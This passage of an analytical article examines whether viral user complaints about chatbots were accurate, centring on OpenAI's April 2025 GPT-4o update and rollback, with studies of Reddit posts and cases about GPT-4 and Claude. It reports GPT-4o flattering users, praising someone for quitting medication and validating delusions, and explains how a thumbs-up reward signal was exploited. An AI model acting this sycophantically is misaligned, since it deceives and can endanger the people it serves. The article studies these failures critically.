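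Slow growth therefore takes a long time to register. If the limit is 2%, the share stays at 5% and the stake is always the maximum, wealth grows by 3% a day. It passes 10 after 78 days and 30 after 116.

When Dai and colleagues ran the method on the historical posts while monitoring three features, it produced an alert, dated 29 October 2024, about therapy-related posts. Monitoring only that feature would have moved the date to 20 October, and monitoring all 64 would have moved it to mid-December. They argue that the alert came months before OpenAI or the public seemed aware of the psychological effects. But their own timeline shows that OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance in a document about GPT-4o in August 2024, and that newspapers were covering therapy with chatbots by late October. The alert would still have added evidence that the topic was growing, which those sources lacked.

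Nobody was running PuLSE in 2024, and the researchers chose the therapy features after learning that the subject had become important. A feature about gratitude towards ChatGPT would also have set off an alert in October or November, but they concede that people might not have thought to track it.

The result also depends heavily on how well the software has learned a feature. The set from March 2023 already included a feature about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but that feature represented later posts so poorly that it never raised an alert. The nearest feature in the second set, about medical and psychological advice, would have raised an alert on 19 February 2025 if three features were being watched, almost four months later than the better version.

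People who post on Reddit are more likely than typical users to be young, male, white and educated. This skew matters less for detecting change than for estimating prevalence, because a skewed sample can still show a trend if the skew stays the same. It becomes a serious problem if a different kind of person starts posting. Dai and colleagues found that the daily mix of new and returning posters stayed fairly stable, which is reassuring but doesn't show who those people were.

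Even when an alert is correct, the cause of the change remains unclear. Therapy posts may have multiplied because GPT-4o behaved differently, because more people were using ChatGPT for support, or because talking about it had become more acceptable. The researchers also fitted a separate trend model to all three years, with each topic's history drawn as a line of straight segments. The therapy line bends upwards on 13 May 2024, the day of GPT-4o's release. But they allowed bends only on the dates of 12 major releases, and the nearest other dates were 10 January and 30 July, so a rise that began a few weeks before or after GPT-4o's release might have produced the same bend. They describe the match as striking but make no formal claim about cause.

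The PuLSE paper also acknowledges that its trend model handles short spikes poorly. The model smooths the data over 30 days, so a topic that became ten times as common for four days would appear to peak at only 2.2 times its usual level. The daily tests are no better suited to brief events. A new test places no bet on its first day. With a limit of 2%, even a feature that appeared in every post on the forum for four days would raise the gambler's wealth to only about 7.8, short of the 10 needed for an alert. PuLSE is designed for gradual shifts, such as the growth of therapy posts, and would probably have been too slow to detect the effects of an update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

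### Choosing how long to look before and after

Comparing two fixed periods around a release is simpler than continuous monitoring, but the result depends on the periods' length. Rahimzadeh and colleagues started with 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums, written between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to identify which chatbots each post mentioned and whether its author was positive, neutral or negative. They then compared equal periods before and after each release. They based the length on how often the company released models, which gave 46 days for OpenAI and 104 for Google.

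The change in sentiment was statistically significant around 17 of the 35 releases. The researchers add that their tests treat posts as independent, although the same people post repeatedly and discussion comes in bursts. Some of the weaker results might therefore not be significant in a test that allowed for people copying each other.

To see whether the length of the periods mattered, they repeated the analysis of themes for six releases with periods as short as a fifth of the original. They warn that the smallest samples, 24 posts from before DeepSeek R1's release and 85 from before Grok 3's, became unreliable. In a sample of 24, a single post changes a theme's share by about 4 percentage points. The changes measured over the short periods correlated only weakly with the original results, at 0.28 for R1 and 0.34 for Grok 3.

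Small samples may not fully explain the low correlations. The short period before Claude 4 contained 236 posts, far more than Grok 3's, yet the correlation was just 0.30. People may have discussed different things in the first days after the release than in the following weeks. For GPT-4o and GPT-5, whose short periods contained at least 406 posts, the correlations were above 0.7.

A longer study period captures more posts, but also more events that could explain a change in them. In the 104 days after Google released Gemini 2.5, the company replaced the model with a newer version, held its annual conference and changed what free users could do. Complaints about declining performance rose, as did enthusiasm for new video tools, but the overall share of negative posts hardly changed. Rahimzadeh and colleagues caution against attributing the changes to a single cause.

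Averaging over a long period can also hide a short episode. If complaints rise tenfold for four days and then return to normal, the average over 46 days is only 78% higher than before. In the study, the share of negative posts about OpenAI's models fell by 2.5 points over the 46 days after GPT-4.1 came out in mid-April 2025, even though those days cover the whole episode of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The study's list of releases doesn't include that update.

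A reader can guard against both errors by counting posts day by day, choosing the periods before looking at the results, and reporting how many posts each period contains. To study viral screenshots, the reader would also need a different collection of posts, because Rahimzadeh and colleagues left out image-only posts, and Dai and colleagues dropped posts with fewer than ten words in the title and text combined. A screenshot of a fawning reply under the title "What happened to ChatGPT?" would be missing from both studies.

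## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its rollback

On 25 April 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the company had updated GPT-4o and "improved both intelligence and personality". Users then filled X and Reddit with screenshots of ChatGPT praising them excessively, and two days after the announcement Altman called the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". The users were right that the model had changed, which OpenAI's own tests had missed. But many of the posts were jokes, and readers could not verify most of the famous ones.

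### The sequence of events

The dates come mainly from the account OpenAI published on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes what happened inside the company. For that article, The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users* (2025) gives dates for many of the popular posts.

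| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What users did |
|---|---|---|
| March | Released a version of GPT-4o known internally as GG | Emailed Altman about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT |
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the new version, HH | – |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the release and announced it | Began complaining about it |
| Saturday 26 April | Monitored early use | Posted a gushing reply on Reddit that got 26,000 upvotes in two days |
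| Sunday 27 April | Decided to withdraw HH, and changed its system prompt late at night | Spread memes and screenshots, one with 21,000 likes in a day |
| Monday 28 April | Began the rollback | Posted an exchange about radio signals coming through the walls |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the rollback and published a first account | Continued to post examples |
| Friday 2 May | Published a longer account | – |

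Altman first conceded the problem on the day the release finished. When an X user said GPT-4o felt like a "yes-man", he replied, "yeah it glazes too much / will fix", using slang for heaping praise on someone. Know Your Meme's *What's With All The Jokes About GPT-4o 'Glazing' Its Users?* (2025) dates the reply to 25 April, before the most popular screenshots appeared.

The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the earlier version before paying users. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* reports that everyone had it by late Tuesday. For part of Monday and Tuesday, two people using GPT-4o could therefore have been talking to different versions of it.

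### The best-known posts

One Reddit user asked ChatGPT about a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". Willison (2025) quotes the reply, which called the idea "genius" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". According to the post's title, ChatGPT also recommended putting $30,000 into it. The request was a joke, but it must have been detailed, because the reply praises the user's thinking on production, safety and marketing and singles out a product called "Personalized Piles". Playing along with an obvious joke isn't necessarily sycophantic, but advice to spend $30,000 is harder to excuse as banter. The poster published the prompt, so others could have tried it while HH was still running. Willison doesn't mention testing it himself.

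Another Reddit screenshot showed ChatGPT telling a user it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), crediting BBC News, says only that the chatbot "appeared" to say this. That wording leaves open whether the exchange took place and whether the user was taking medication.

A similar exchange on X was certainly staged. On 28 April AISafetyMemes, an account that often criticises AI, posted a message in which the writer claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, because the family had made radio signals come through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "good for you for standing up for yourself", and said it was proud of the writer. VentureBeat (2025) called the message an "example prompt". Its follow-up article, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains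 what went wrong* (2025), described a user "pretending" to have paranoid delusions, apparently the same case. Neither article mentions an attempt to verify the exchange.

The two medication posts are easy to confuse, and one may have inspired the other. Retellings also tend to omit the staging. Georgetown Law's brief lists ChatGPT's endorsement of stopping medication among users' reports. A reader of these accounts could easily count two or three patients when there may have been none.

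The radio-signals post is also hard to interpret because its date shows only the latest time the conversation could have happened. OpenAI had changed the system prompt the night before the post. If AISafetyMemes ran the test on Monday, the reply suggests that the new prompt hadn't stopped the worst behaviour. If the account ran it earlier in the weekend, the reply shows how the model behaved before the change.

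The toaster post, from 27 April, parodied a moral dilemma. A user told ChatGPT they had saved a toaster by sacrificing three cows and two cats, and it reassured them. Live Science, which credits Mashable, again uses the word "appeared" in its account. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the scenario as make-believe. It also mentions a user who feigned an eating disorder to see how ChatGPT would respond.

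Many of the lesser-known posts were staged too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT said it "has potential". The writer Josh Whiton asked ChatGPT to estimate his IQ in deliberately misspelled, ungrammatical English, and it guessed between 130 and 145. This was a clever test because the only evidence in the message suggested a lower IQ. Another user complained to ChatGPT about its flattery, and it praised him for noticing.

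The most troubling claim came from an X account that posted several screenshots of a conversation that, in the poster's words, ended in "an open endorsement for engaging in terrorism". It is one of the hardest claims to assess because the chatbot's reply depends on everything said before it, and VentureBeat repeats the poster's description without quoting the reply.

The X user signulll wrote that his non-technical sister had messaged him to say that ChatGPT was validating her constantly and that she was finding it hard to trust. Her complaint was among the least dramatic, but it may have been among the most informative because she was apparently describing her ordinary use rather than joining in a joke. However, it reached the public secondhand, without any of her conversations with ChatGPT.

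### Complaints from before the update

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) use the episode to argue for collecting users' reports systematically. They place the update in the third week of April, several days before the release date OpenAI gives. They cite two posts on X as examples of users noticing that ChatGPT had become worse even at quantitative tasks.

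Both posts seem to be older than the update. X builds the time of posting into the identifying number of each post, and anyone can recover it:

time = (post number ÷ 2²², rounded down) + 1,288,834,974,657

The result is the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970, in Universal Time. It dates one of the two posts, 1913596114156028013, to about 14:10 on 19 April 2025, and the other to early on 18 April. As a check, the same calculation gives early on 27 April for the post by the user who complained to ChatGPT about its flattery, which matches the date on Know Your Meme.

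Complaints made on 18 and 19 April can't have been about a release that began on the 24th. The posters may have been using GG, the March version, or been among the few people who received HH early through the A/B test, whose dates OpenAI hasn't given. Dai and colleagues cite the posts as evidence of poor performance, not flattery, so the posts don't show that the flattery had already begun.

There is evidence that GPT-4o was sycophantic before the April 2025 update. Know Your Meme notes that people had already called it too agreeable. Goedecke writes in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that people had mocked OpenAI's models for sycophancy "for months". He had already advised users to pretend that their work was someone else's so that ChatGPT would praise it less. Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates, which included one called GG, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

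The emails Altman received in March support the same conclusion. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said that this had brought the "new behaviour" to the company's attention.

HH therefore strengthened an existing tendency. This makes it harder to date the screenshots by their content, because some of the gushing replies people posted that weekend could have come from GG.

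### How OpenAI explained the cause

According to OpenAI's longer account, the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's "early assessment" was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates each reply with a weighted mix of signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. One change in the update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. According to OpenAI, the combined changes weakened the main signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

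An invented example shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this. Suppose an honest reply to a bad business plan earns one point more than a flattering reply, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4 points. If the model was equally likely to give either reply before training, Shapira and colleagues' idealised formula, with a training strength (β) of 10, gives these results:

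| Changes included | Lead of the honest reply | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.005% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 0.25% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 12% |
| All three | −0.2 | 88% |

Someone who tested each change separately would see about one flattering reply in 400 and might approve all three. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, so nobody outside the company can say how closely its case resembled this example.

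The user who gives a reply a thumbs up or down also wrote the prompt, which makes these ratings a weaker guide to honesty. For example, a man who wants to put his pension into a friend's food truck rates the advice against it. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, cites a suggestion by the AI researcher John Schulman that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict these ratings, and that this model was too easy for GPT-4o to exploit.

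It isn't clear how new this reward was. In *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who understood the account to mean that the company had never used thumbs data as an additional reward before. But OpenAI's first account, published on 29 April, presents thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. OpenAI may have used the data earlier in some other form. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who investigated HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, which could be true whether or not the signal was new.

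The system prompt may also have contributed. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared copies that a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT before and after the Sunday change. The earlier prompt told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference" and to try to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI hadn't confirmed that removing this instruction was part of the fix, but on 30 April Willison decided to believe that it was, in the absence of a denial.

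That explanation was incomplete. Lambert points out that OpenAI had changed not only the model's instructions but also its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, similarly argued that sycophancy trained into the weights can't simply be switched off with a prompt. After reading OpenAI's longer account, Willison described the new prompt as a temporary fix.

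Screenshots could not have shown why the update made GPT-4o sycophantic, and the outsiders who came closest to explaining it used other information. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, drew on what he knew about how companies build chatbots. He blamed the use of A/B tests to shape their personalities, which is close to part of OpenAI's explanation.

### Why the tests before launch missed it

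OpenAI's offline evaluations, which it runs on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees the model, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results for HH looked good. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had instructed its models to avoid it in its Model Spec.

The safety tests that could stop a launch focused on direct harm by malicious users more than on whether the model would approve a well-meaning person's terrible idea. They also included some checks on sensitive subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but hadn't made this research part of its launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

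The A/B test was misleading for a different reason. OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to a handful and tested them on some of its users. According to four employees, HH stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. OpenAI's metrics in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies and patterns of use. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had been trained to win, so if flattery brought in more thumbs-ups, it would count as an improvement.

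Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to HH at length and said it felt off. A team member told the Times that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

The sources disagree on how clearly staff identified the problem. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing three employees, report that the Model Behavior team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and their article mentions the channel before the decision to launch. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy informally but recorded only a general unease in the review. OpenAI wrote its account within a week of the rollback, when memories were fresh, but it had an interest in making the warning sound vague. The employees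 spoke months later, though several of them gave the same specific detail.

OpenAI says it launched HH because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and calls this "the wrong call". Lambert is fairly sympathetic, because he estimates that a company checks perhaps hundreds of signals before a release, and researchers learn to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. Mowshowitz would let the testers block a release unless someone could persuade them to withdraw their objection. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.

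### Private approval and public complaint

The people in the A/B test liked HH and OpenAI's most vocal users hated it, partly because the two groups were judging different things. A thumbs-up records that one person liked one reply, while many of those who complained on X had seen what ChatGPT was telling other users.

A hypothetical user, Priya, makes a passing remark, and ChatGPT tells her it is profound. If she takes this as an honest opinion, she would naturally give it a thumbs-up. That evening she opens Reddit and finds the screenshot with 26,000 upvotes, in which ChatGPT tells a stranger, "You're 1000% right." The compliment now means much less to her, even though her own conversation hasn't changed.

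Praise is informative only if good work gets it more often than bad work. If a chatbot praises 90% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones, its praise is three times as likely for a good idea. If it praises 98% of good ideas and 95% of bad ones, its praise carries almost no information. Priya can't tell these two chatbots apart from the reply to her own remark. She would have to send the chatbot some bad ideas or compare its replies to her with its replies to other people.

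Participants in a small trial have little chance to compare their experiences. If one user in 100,000 posts a screenshot, a trial with 200,000 people would produce two posts, which would look like isolated oddities. A release to 500 million people would produce 5,000, and users could recognise the pattern from these.

The approval data had advantages over the posted complaints. OpenAI knew how many people had used each version and could compare the versions directly, without relying on whoever felt like posting. But it chose the wrong thing to measure. The people who posted complaints noticed the right problem, though they were self-selected and some mainly wanted to make people laugh.

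Their complaints don't show that most users disliked HH. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said in a Reddit Q&A that some users had appreciated its outgoing, emoji-rich style, particularly for brainstorming and design. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* reports that "lots of users seemed to like" the sycophancy. People may well have preferred HH, as the A/B test indicated, at least for the length of the trial. People can prefer a chatbot that gives them worse advice, because they often discover that the advice was bad only much later, or never.

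In its first account, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Short-term feedback could miss a case like that of the sister who stopped trusting ChatGPT. She might have approved of any one of the replies and still concluded, after enough of them, that the praise was worthless.

### What the posts got right and what they left open

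Any individual screenshot could have been forged, but this mattered little for the general claim of sycophancy once OpenAI had admitted the fault. The company said HH had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The admission is credible because OpenAI had good reason to play the problem down. But it doesn't authenticate any particular screenshot, so a journalist who wanted to write that ChatGPT had congratulated a real patient for giving up medication would still need to see that patient's conversation.

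The posts also served as informal repetition, since different people asked about a novelty business, their own intelligence and a toaster, and got much the same adoring tone. Dai and colleagues compare the more inventive posts to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. They mention prompts about mathematics and "pickle rick", and monologues by unsavoury fictional characters. Unlike proper testers, though, the people posting had no reason to publish attempts that produced a sensible answer.

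The update also didn't affect all users in the same way. In *AI 114 Liars Sycophants and Cheaters*, the writer Ben Hoffman says he seemed to have been "insulated" from the problem. He suspected this was because his custom instructions told ChatGPT to stick to facts and mechanisms and not to make value judgements unless he asked. On X, signulll said the update was ignoring custom instructions. The two may have written very different instructions, or one of them may have misjudged the cause of ChatGPT's behavior.

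The 26,000 upvotes came from people reacting to one exchange. The posts can't show whether HH flattered users in 5% of replies or 50%, or how much more sycophantic it was than GG. The comparison with GG is especially difficult because GG was sycophantic too, and some people had only just begun to look for sycophancy.

Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a rate of sycophancy for HH, and outsiders had only a few days to test it. Lambert complains that OpenAI never gave the version an official identifier, so a test result labelled "GPT-4o" might refer to HH, GG or something older.

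OpenAI was in a much better position to produce a figure. HH and at least one other version had answered real users during the A/B test, and if the company kept those replies, it could have scored them for sycophancy afterwards. It later compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in this way.

The closest thing to an outside count comes from Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes. Leahy said that when the update arrived, he began receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" by email each day. He called this "purely anecdotal", and it comes from a single inbox. But people who email a stranger their theory of consciousness usually mean it, so the spread of joke posts about flattery can't easily explain the increase. If the figure is accurate, the update may have encouraged more people to believe that they had made a great discovery.

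The posts multiplied within a day or two of the release, which suggests that HH was at fault but doesn't prove it. Altman had just announced that ChatGPT had a better personality, and by Sunday the flattery was a popular joke, so the earliest complaints deserve the most weight.

On the evening of 27 April, a careful reader had good reason to believe that GPT-4o had become more sycophantic for many kinds of user. The posts covered unrelated subjects and began soon after a known change. OpenAI's chief executive had also agreed with the complaint twice already, which was stronger evidence than another hundred screenshots would have been.

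### Whether the posts caused the rollback

OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear how much public complaints influenced the rollback. The company says that after the release it spent two days "monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", and that by Sunday the model clearly wasn't meeting its expectations. "User feedback" could mean thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, messages to the company, posts on X, or all of them. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints in its first account, where it thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this".

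Others have been more definite. Engadget reported that the rollback followed users' complaints, and Transformer wrote that OpenAI "was forced to" withdraw the update. Dai and colleagues say that OpenAI noticed because enough people had posted about the same problem. They conjecture that likes, reposts and X's ranking of posts roughly added up individual reports, showing that many users had the problem and agreed it was bad.

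The order of events gives their view some support. When OpenAI launched HH, it already had good offline results, a good A/B test and a warning from its testers. By Sunday it had decided to withdraw HH. Unless the company changed its mind about the old evidence, new evidence must have arrived in between. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the wider public would probably have remained favourable, since people in the trial had liked HH. The public complaints were new, and Altman was reading them, because he answered one on Friday.

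That argument isn't decisive. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT in ways that a small trial can't fully represent, and data from the full release might have revealed something the A/B test had missed. The employees who had objected to HH may also have pressed their case again with the screenshots as evidence, in which case the posts helped them win an argument that had started inside the company. Deciding between these possibilities would require OpenAI's internal messages and usage data from that weekend.

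Lambert writes that a surprising number of respected people in the AI community thought OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose and rolled back the update only because of the reaction. He rejects this and attributes the episode to errors in training and evaluation. Even if the sycophancy was an accident, the posts could still have prompted the rollback by alerting OpenAI to a mistake it was glad to correct.

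Dai and colleagues compare the episode with Reddit threads from about the same time that described people developing "spiritual delusions" during long conversations with ChatGPT. Many of those cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update couldn't have been the whole cause. OpenAI took no similarly decisive public action over them. Dai and colleagues suspect this was partly because Reddit and magazine features emphasise individual stories, which make a weaker case that a system is at fault.

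They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that delusions built up over weeks are harder to fix than a sudden change OpenAI could reverse in a day. This explanation seems more convincing, since complaints about flattery also did well on Reddit, where the most popular screenshot got its 26,000 upvotes. OpenAI already had a remedy for HH, and public pressure is more likely to work when the remedy is quick and easy.

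Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to GG, the version from late March. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says it went back to a version from November 2024, but OpenAI describes a return to "the previous GPT-4o version", which fits the March date better. The rollback was only a partial fix, since GG was one of the versions Altman had just called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant giving up improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

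## How often viral complaints about chatbots proved right

OpenAI admitted within days that the users who complained about GPT-4o in April 2025 were right, but one correct complaint is not enough to judge how far to trust the next surge of posts. Other complaints have also spread widely, often vaguer ones that a chatbot had become stupid, lazy or careless. Later evidence shows how accurate several of them were.

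### The claim that GPT-4 was getting worse

By July 2023, many AI enthusiasts had believed for a couple of months that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, was getting worse. Some thought OpenAI had deliberately weakened it to cut computing costs, but the company denied this. Willison (2023), in *20th July 2023*, thought it more likely that people were noticing flaws now that the novelty had worn off.

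Outsiders could check for changes in GPT-4 because OpenAI had kept the March and June versions available through its API. Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to both in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the March version correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers and the June version 2.4%.

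Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in this test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would score 0%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that neither version was working out the answer, and that GPT-4's usual guess had changed from "prime" to "composite".

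In a revised version of their study, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June, when it called 99.7% of the numbers composite. The March score may not reflect real skill, because it depends on which composites the researchers chose. They drew them at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 67% of composites end in 5 or an even digit. Someone who called all numbers with those endings composite and the rest prime would also score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded such easy cases. GPT-4 may have used this shortcut, but the matching score doesn't prove that it did.

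GPT-4's accuracy on a second task fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, a drop that is harder to explain as a switched guess. The task was to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

The prompt asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, but the June version did not. Its average answer was 10 characters long, down from about 2,160 in March. The instruction added 56.6 percentage points to the March score but only 3.2 to the June score, so without it the March version must have scored about 27% and the June version about 32%. The June version was no worse at answering without steps, but it had stopped writing out the steps that made the March version accurate.

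Narayanan and Kapoor call this a change in behaviour rather than capability. A model gets its abilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, and companies regularly adjust its behaviour afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the distinction is little comfort to a user whose usual prompts have stopped working. It also applies to sycophancy, since a model can start flattering people without losing any ability.

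The complaint was therefore partly right. GPT-4 had changed, and some prompts got much worse results. But it had improved on questions that required combining several facts, and the older GPT-3.5's score on the prime number test rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The study contains no evidence that OpenAI weakened GPT-4 on purpose, and Zaharia confirmed that he and his colleagues weren't suggesting it. They tested the API, so their results don't show directly what people encountered in the ChatGPT app.

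Willison doubted that there had been a decline, but he thought "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". Users had no record of changes to check their impressions against.

### GPT-4's "laziness"

Late in 2023, more and more users complained of bad or incomplete answers, especially when they asked for computer code. The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reported that people had been saying for months that the model was getting worse. In a post from ChatGPT's X account on 8 December, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints about laziness, but said it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that "this certainly isn't intentional". One person asked in reply how a model could behave differently if nobody had changed anything.

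In a statement quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI said it didn't think the model had changed itself, but that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded" and customers and employees might take a long time to notice. OpenAI's denial ruled out an update after November. The November version could still have done less work than its predecessor, and users might not have complained until December.

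In February 2024 Altman said that GPT-4 should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). This suggests that OpenAI considered the behaviour real and had tried to correct it. But none of these statements includes a count of incomplete answers before and after, so the complaint is only partly confirmed.

A more recent mistake gives some reason to take such complaints seriously. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that on 10 January 2026 the company shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time at two settings because users preferred faster replies. It also accidentally shortened the time at the Extended setting, which is meant for harder questions, and didn't restore it until 4 February. OpenAI doesn't explain in the notes how it discovered the error. Anyone who complained in late January that ChatGPT was thinking less at the Extended setting would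 have been right.

### Claude in August and September 2025

In early August 2025 users began reporting that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three faults in the systems that run Claude were responsible:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a faulty setting occasionally made very unsuitable words likely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
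- At about the same time, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for chips. This sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it distributed work between servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too, so some users got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing wrong.

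Even when a fault is real, many of the complaints about it may have other causes. Suppose ordinary mistakes spoil 5% of Claude's answers, every misrouted request also goes badly, and people are equally likely to complain about either. The fault would then account for about one complaint in seven if 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and about four in five if 16% were. On Google's cloud service, the routing error affected fewer than 4 requests in a million, so people who complained about Claude there were almost certainly describing something else.

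Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company knew complaints were increasing online but couldn't connect them to particular changes, because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Repeating an exchange didn't reliably confirm a complaint either, because with the compiler fault the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced that fault on Sonnet 4, although it suspected that the model was affected.

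User reports eventually helped. Anthropic noticed complaints about an older model, Opus 3, that matched the compiler fault, and withdrew the code from that model too. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September. The trouble had lasted much longer than the four days, 28 to 31 August, that Rahimzadeh and colleagues mention in their study of Reddit posts.

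The complaint that Claude had become worse is therefore confirmed. Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't verify that, but the faults are enough to explain the complaints.

### Comparing the verdicts

A milder complaint was that ChatGPT's closing "Would you like me to..." is people-pleasing. In March 2026 OpenAI updated a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, to use fewer teasers such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". OpenAI evidently agreed that its chatbot had a similar habit, but didn't call it sycophancy.

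The table sets these cases beside others from earlier sections.

| Complaint | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 is getting worse (2023) | The June version did worse than the March version on some tasks and better on others | Partly confirmed |
| OpenAI weakened GPT-4 to save money (2023) | OpenAI denied it, and the comparison of versions offered no evidence for it | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-4 has become lazy (late 2023) | OpenAI accepted the behaviour, denied a recent update and later announced an improvement | Partly confirmed |
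| Google told a user it is safe to leave dogs in cars (May 2024) | Google said the answer never appeared, but published no records | Unconfirmed |
| ChatGPT has begun starting conversations by itself (September 2024) | The exchange was real, but ChatGPT was answering a message that appeared blank | Wrong |
| GPT-4o flatters everyone (April 2025) | OpenAI admitted the fault and withdrew the update | Confirmed |
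| Claude's answers have become worse (August 2025) | Anthropic found three faults | Confirmed |
| ChatGPT's closing offers are people-pleasing (2025) | OpenAI reduced similar phrases in a later model | Partly confirmed |

These verdicts don't show how often viral complaints are right. The table includes only cases that someone investigated or the company responded to, and both are more likely when a complaint has substance. Suppose 30 of 100 viral complaints are right. If evidence eventually settles 60% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the record will contain 18 complaints that proved right and 7 that proved wrong. Viral complaints would then appear to be right 72% of the time instead of 30%.

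Many different findings could also seem to confirm a vague complaint. Chen and colleagues tested two models on eight tasks, which gave them 16 chances to find a decline. People complain about chatbots all the time, so almost any fault a company discovers will follow complaints that seem to have predicted it.

Other biases make the complaints look less accurate than they were. A company can leave a true complaint unconfirmed by publishing nothing, and outsiders may be unable to test a model once the company withdraws it. The verdicts are also limited evidence about sycophancy in particular, since most of the complaints were about quality of work and only the one about GPT-4o clearly fits the definition.

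### Which faults go viral

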